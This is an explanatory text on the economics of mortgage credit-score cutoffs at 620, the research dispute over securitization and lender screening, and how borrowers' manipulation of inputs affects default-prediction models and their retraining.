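The number 620 came from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. In 1995 Fannie Mae told lenders that borrowers with scores of 620 or less were a very small group but accounted for about half of eventual defaults. In 1997 it told them to look especially carefully at applicants below 620, but still allowed them to approve applicants with good compensating factors.

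Keys and colleagues studied more than a million subprime home loans from 2001 to 2006 that were sold to private investors. Among loans with little or no documentation of income, more than twice as many went to borrowers with credit scores just above 620 as to those just below. The loans just above 620 also defaulted more often within two years, by about one percentage point, compared with an average default rate of 5%. The loan terms and the borrowers' other recorded characteristics were similar on both sides.

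Their explanation is that investors treated 620 as a mark of quality, so lenders could sell loans above it more easily and checked those applicants less carefully. The number of fully documented loans jumped at 600 instead, but their defaults did not. That makes sense if soft information matters less when the lender already has proof of income.

*Securitization and Moral Hazard* (Bubb and Kaufman, 2009) argues that lenders would have used a cut-off even if they kept every loan. Checking an applicant by hand has a fixed cost, so it is worth doing only when the risk of default is high enough. Suppose a check costs 1% of the loan and catches one in five of the people who would default, and each default loses the whole loan. The check saves more than it costs only if the applicant's risk is above 5%.

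Now take 100 applicants at that point, five of whom would default. If the lender checks them, it catches one of the five and makes 99 loans, of which four, or 4.0%, default. If it doesn't check, it makes 100 loans and five default. The default rate jumps by a percentage point at the cut-off, although the applicants on either side are almost identical. This simple version can't explain why the number of loans doubled, since checking removes only one applicant in 100. Lenders must also have turned away or discouraged many people below 620 who would have repaid.

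The two explanations imply different resale patterns. If easier resale caused the jump in defaults at 620, the share of loans that lenders sold should also jump there. Keys and colleagues couldn't check this with their main data, which contained only sold loans. Bubb and Kaufman used data on loans issued from 2003 to 2007, including loans that lenders had kept. The table gives their estimates of the change at 620, in percentage points.

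| Type of loan | Change in default rate | Change in share of loans sold |
|---|---|---|
| Small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy | +2.1 | +0.4 |
| Too large for them to buy | +2.8 (not statistically significant) | +4.7 |
| Low documentation | +5.9 | −1.4 |

Low-documentation loans, on which Keys and colleagues had based their argument, had the largest jump in defaults and no increase in the share sold.

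Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) replied in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* that private investors and the government-sponsored companies were separate markets. As Keys, Piskorski and colleagues summarise the argument in *Mortgage Financing in the Housing Boom and Bust*, Bubb and Kaufman had combined loans from both markets, which hid the effect. In the same data, low-documentation loans for private investors showed a jump in both resale and defaults, and no other group showed a jump in defaults. Lenders also sold loans just above 620 more than a month sooner than loans just below it. Records from one large subprime lender showed more self-employed borrowers just above 620 than just below. The lender knew this but did not tell investors.

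In *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*, Bubb and Kaufman (2011) had already answered an earlier version of this reply. They found that 18% of the loans small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy had at some point moved between those companies and private investors, so the markets were not separate. Among loans that the two companies bought, the default rate rose by 3.2 percentage points, from 16.8%, at a credit score of 620. Keys and colleagues had found no such jump, a result Bubb and Kaufman could not reproduce.

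Bubb and Kaufman also object to studying low-documentation loans alone, because deciding whether to ask for documents is part of checking an applicant. If lenders check less carefully above a credit score of 620, riskier people with those scores can get a loan without proving their income. The default rate for low-documentation loans rose from 22% just below 620 to 30% just above, while the rate for full-documentation loans rose only from 25% to 26%.

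The size of the effect also counts against the resale explanation. In the data from one lender, the share of loans sold rose by 1.7 points at 620, from over 90%, while defaults rose by about 10 points, from about 12%. Such a small change in the chance of selling a loan seems unlikely to have changed a lender's behaviour so much. Bubb and Kaufman also found no economically significant difference in how long loans took to sell, so faster sales seem unlikely to explain the effect either.

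Both sides also examined laws against predatory lending in Georgia and New Jersey that made it riskier to buy certain mortgages for a few months. Keys and colleagues found that the jump in defaults disappeared while the laws were in force and came back after the states weakened them, which they took as evidence that resale was the cause. Bubb and Kaufman point out that the laws also restricted risky loan terms, so they could have affected defaults directly. They also found that, compared with neighbouring states, the share of loans sold didn't fall in New Jersey and rose by 2.7 percentage points in Georgia, although their data for those years were thin.

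Private issues of mortgage-backed securities fell from $1,146 billion in 2006 to $58 billion in 2008. The most telling evidence is that the number of loans still jumped sharply at 620 in 2008 and 2009, and defaults still rose slightly there. If private investors' demand had been the only reason for the cut-off, the cut-off should have vanished. Lenders therefore had reasons of their own to use it, and the jump in defaults is poor evidence about the effect of resale. Resale could still have made lenders careless in general, as Rajan and colleagues' results suggest, because those results don't depend on what happened at 620.

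Under both explanations, using 620 as a cut-off changed what the score indicated about risk. When lenders treated applicants with either score alike, 621 indicated slightly less risk than 619. Once lenders checked applicants at 619 but not those at 621, borrowers with a score of 621 were the worse risk.

### When applicants alter an input

Borrowers and sellers can also change the inputs to a model. Keys, Piskorski and colleagues describe Ben-David's finding that some home sales during the boom had artificially inflated prices. Suppose a home is worth 200,000 but the contract states a price of 220,000. A loan of 198,000 then appears to be 90% of the home's value when it is actually 99%. Inflated sales were common in low-income neighbourhoods and were associated with high default rates in the crisis.

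Gamba and Hennessy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, work out how such manipulation affects a model that predicts default. A lender starts with clean data from borrowers who had no reason to alter it, and estimates *a* and *b* correctly. The lender then announces the model and sets each new borrower's interest rate so that it expects to break even. Each borrower knows their true *x* but can report a higher figure at a cost, and does so if it saves them more than that in interest. Later, the lender refits the model to the reported figures and the repayments.

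Borrowers who look risky gain the most from inflating their scores, because raising the predicted chance of repayment from 70% to 80% cuts the break-even interest rate by more than raising it from 80% to 90%. Weak applicants therefore inflate their scores more often, which makes them harder to tell apart from stronger ones.

Gamba and Hennessy prove that if *x* predicted repayment in the clean data, *a*, *b* or both must fall when the model is refitted. Reported figures have gone up while repayments haven't, so the old coefficients would predict too much repayment. In some of their simulations the weight *b* rises, but *a* falls by more than enough to offset the increase.

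The exception is an input that had no predictive value to begin with. If *b* was zero in the clean data, refitting after borrowers inflate the figure gives the same *a* and a *b* of zero, whatever model the lender announced. This assumes that people who inflate the figure are no more likely to default than others with the same true *x*. If they are more likely to default, the inflated figure could begin to predict default.

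### A lender that retrains

Suppose a lender asks applicants how many months' spending they have in savings, *x*. There are three equally large groups, with 0, 1 and 2 months saved, and their true chances of repayment are 70%, 80% and 90%. The clean model is therefore 0.70 + 0.10*x*, using a straight line instead of an S-shaped curve. The lender recovers half of any defaulted loan and its own money costs nothing, so its break-even interest rate for a predicted repayment chance *p* is:

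*rate = 0.5 × (1 − p) / p*

This gives rates of 21.4% for the group with no savings, 12.5% for those with one month of savings and 5.6% for those with two. Now suppose anyone can borrow a month's spending from a relative on the day of the application, at a total cost of 6% of the loan they are applying for. Reporting an extra month would cut the rate by 8.9 points for the group with no savings and by 6.9 for the one-month group, so both do it. The two-month group would save only 5.6 points, so it reports honestly.

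The lender quotes 12.5% to people who should pay 21.4%, and 5.6% to people who should pay 12.5%. Across all three groups, it loses about 3.9 for every 100 it lends. It then refits the model to the new data, announces the result, and does the same with the next set of applicants.

| Round | Model the lender announces | Who adds a month | Repayment by months reported | Refitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
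| 1 | 0.70 + 0.10*x* | Those with 0 or 1 month | 1 month: 70%; 2 months: 85% | 0.55 + 0.15*x* |
| 2 | 0.55 + 0.15*x* | Everyone | 1 month: 70%; 2 months: 80%; 3 months: 90% | 0.60 + 0.10*x* |
| 3 | 0.60 + 0.10*x* | Everyone | Same as round 2 | 0.60 + 0.10*x* |

In round 1, the lender can't tell people with one month's savings from people with two, because both groups report two. In round 2, the steeper model makes an extra month worth more, so everyone overstates their savings by a month. The lender can then correct perfectly by subtracting a month from every report, and the lower starting value of 0.60 does this. The model no longer changes from round 3 onward.

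The predictions are now as accurate as with clean data, even though every report is false. As Gamba and Hennessy point out, manipulation harms prediction less when everyone does it equally than when only some people do. But the borrowers are worse off, because each pays the same interest as under honest reporting, plus 6 for the extra month. A borrower who stopped alone would be misjudged, since the lender would take an honest report of one month to mean none.

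Retraining doesn't always settle on one model. If the extra month costs 8 instead of 6, the lender eventually alternates between 0.55 + 0.15*x* and 0.60 + 0.10*x*, because everyone adds a month under the steeper model and the two-month group stops doing so under the flatter one.

### Rules that allow for manipulation

A lender could instead plan for manipulation before it announces a model. Suppose it starts with 0.75 + 0.05*x*, which gives savings half their weight in the clean data. An extra month would now save a borrower at most about 4.2 points of interest, so nobody adds one at a cost of 6. The predictions are five points too high for the group with no savings and five too low for the group with two months. The lender loses only about 0.1 per 100 lent, and borrowers waste no money on appearances. But if a competitor offered the two-month group a fairer rate, the lender could lose its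 best customers.

A lender would need to underweight an input that people can easily change even if it were a perfectly reliable measure, because the right discount for manipulation depends on how much people gain from changing the input and how much money or effort the change takes. Underweighting it resembles discounting a noisy answer about risk tolerance, but that discount corrects for unreliability.

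In Gamba and Hennessy's simulations, a lender that plans ahead for manipulation gives an input less weight than it has in the clean data if the input's true effect is weak. If the effect is strong and people can only inflate the input by a fixed amount, the lender does better to give it more weight, so that everyone inflates it and a single correction fixes the model. If people can inflate it by any amount, at a cost that rises with the square of the amount, planning ahead leads to almost the same model as repeated retraining. The lender cares only about accurate predictions, so what borrowers spend on manipulation doesn't count against a model.

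Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification, in which people respond to a published rule by altering their inputs, at a cost, to get a better result. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, whose work Gamba and Hennessy cite, developed a method for the case of quadratic costs and tested it in simulations and in a field experiment in Kenya. The practical difficulty for a lender is learning how hard each input is to change. A long record of paying bills on time is much harder to fake than a bank balance on one particular day.

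Some changes that raise a borrower's score are real improvements. A borrower who pays off a credit card to raise their score has less debt afterwards and may well be a better risk. Gamba and Hennessy's model leaves this out because it lets borrowers change only the reported figure. It also leaves out the effect of the interest rate on the borrower. A lender charges more to someone it classes as risky, and the higher monthly payments can themselves cause a default. If many people default on loans at 21%, the lender can't tell from those figures alone how many would have repaid at 12%. Performative prediction is the general term for predictions that change what they predict, and it covers real improvements, the effect of interest rates and manipulation.

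### Repayment and the borrower's interests

Lenders and investment advisers could use some of the same checks. A firm with a screening test could look for an unusual cluster of scores just above the pass mark, which requires no information about outcomes. As the dispute over 620 shows, the firm couldn't tell from the cluster alone who caused it. It would still have to find out whether clients had changed their answers, sales staff had coached them, or the firm itself had treated people above the pass mark differently.

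A firm cannot use the same retraining to correct a risk questionnaire. In the example, the lender could tell from repayments that reported savings had gone up without borrowers becoming more likely to repay. If a salesperson coached every client to answer one level more boldly, the firm would see higher scores but have no equivalent of a default rate to check them against. Investment returns would not help, because two clients in the same fund earn the same return even if only one of them needs the money for a house deposit in eight months.

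Financial advice could lose soft information in a similar way. A human adviser might steer a client with large debts away from an aggressive portfolio despite a high questionnaire score. If a firm replaced that adviser with a rule that used only the score, the clients given aggressive portfolios would be less suited to them on average, just as borrowers with the same credit score became riskier.

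A lender that could predict default perfectly still wouldn't know whether a loan was good for the borrower. In the worked example, the model is accurate and the lender breaks even on the group with no savings by charging 21.4%, but 30 of every 100 borrowers in that group default and may lose their homes. Some borrowers repay only by falling behind on other bills. Keys, Piskorski and colleagues cite research by Melzer, who found that access to payday loans, which are small, expensive and short-term, made it harder for people to pay their bills. They also cite Bucks and Pence, who found that many borrowers didn't know the terms of their own mortgages.

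A default doesn't prove that the loan was a mistake, either. Repayment is the lender's target, but it is only another proxy for the borrower's welfare. Keys, Piskorski and colleagues describe economic models in which mortgages with low early payments benefit risky borrowers on average, even though many of those borrowers default if house prices fall. As with investment advice under Regulation Best Interest, a fair judgement must consider what the lender and borrower could reasonably have known at the start.
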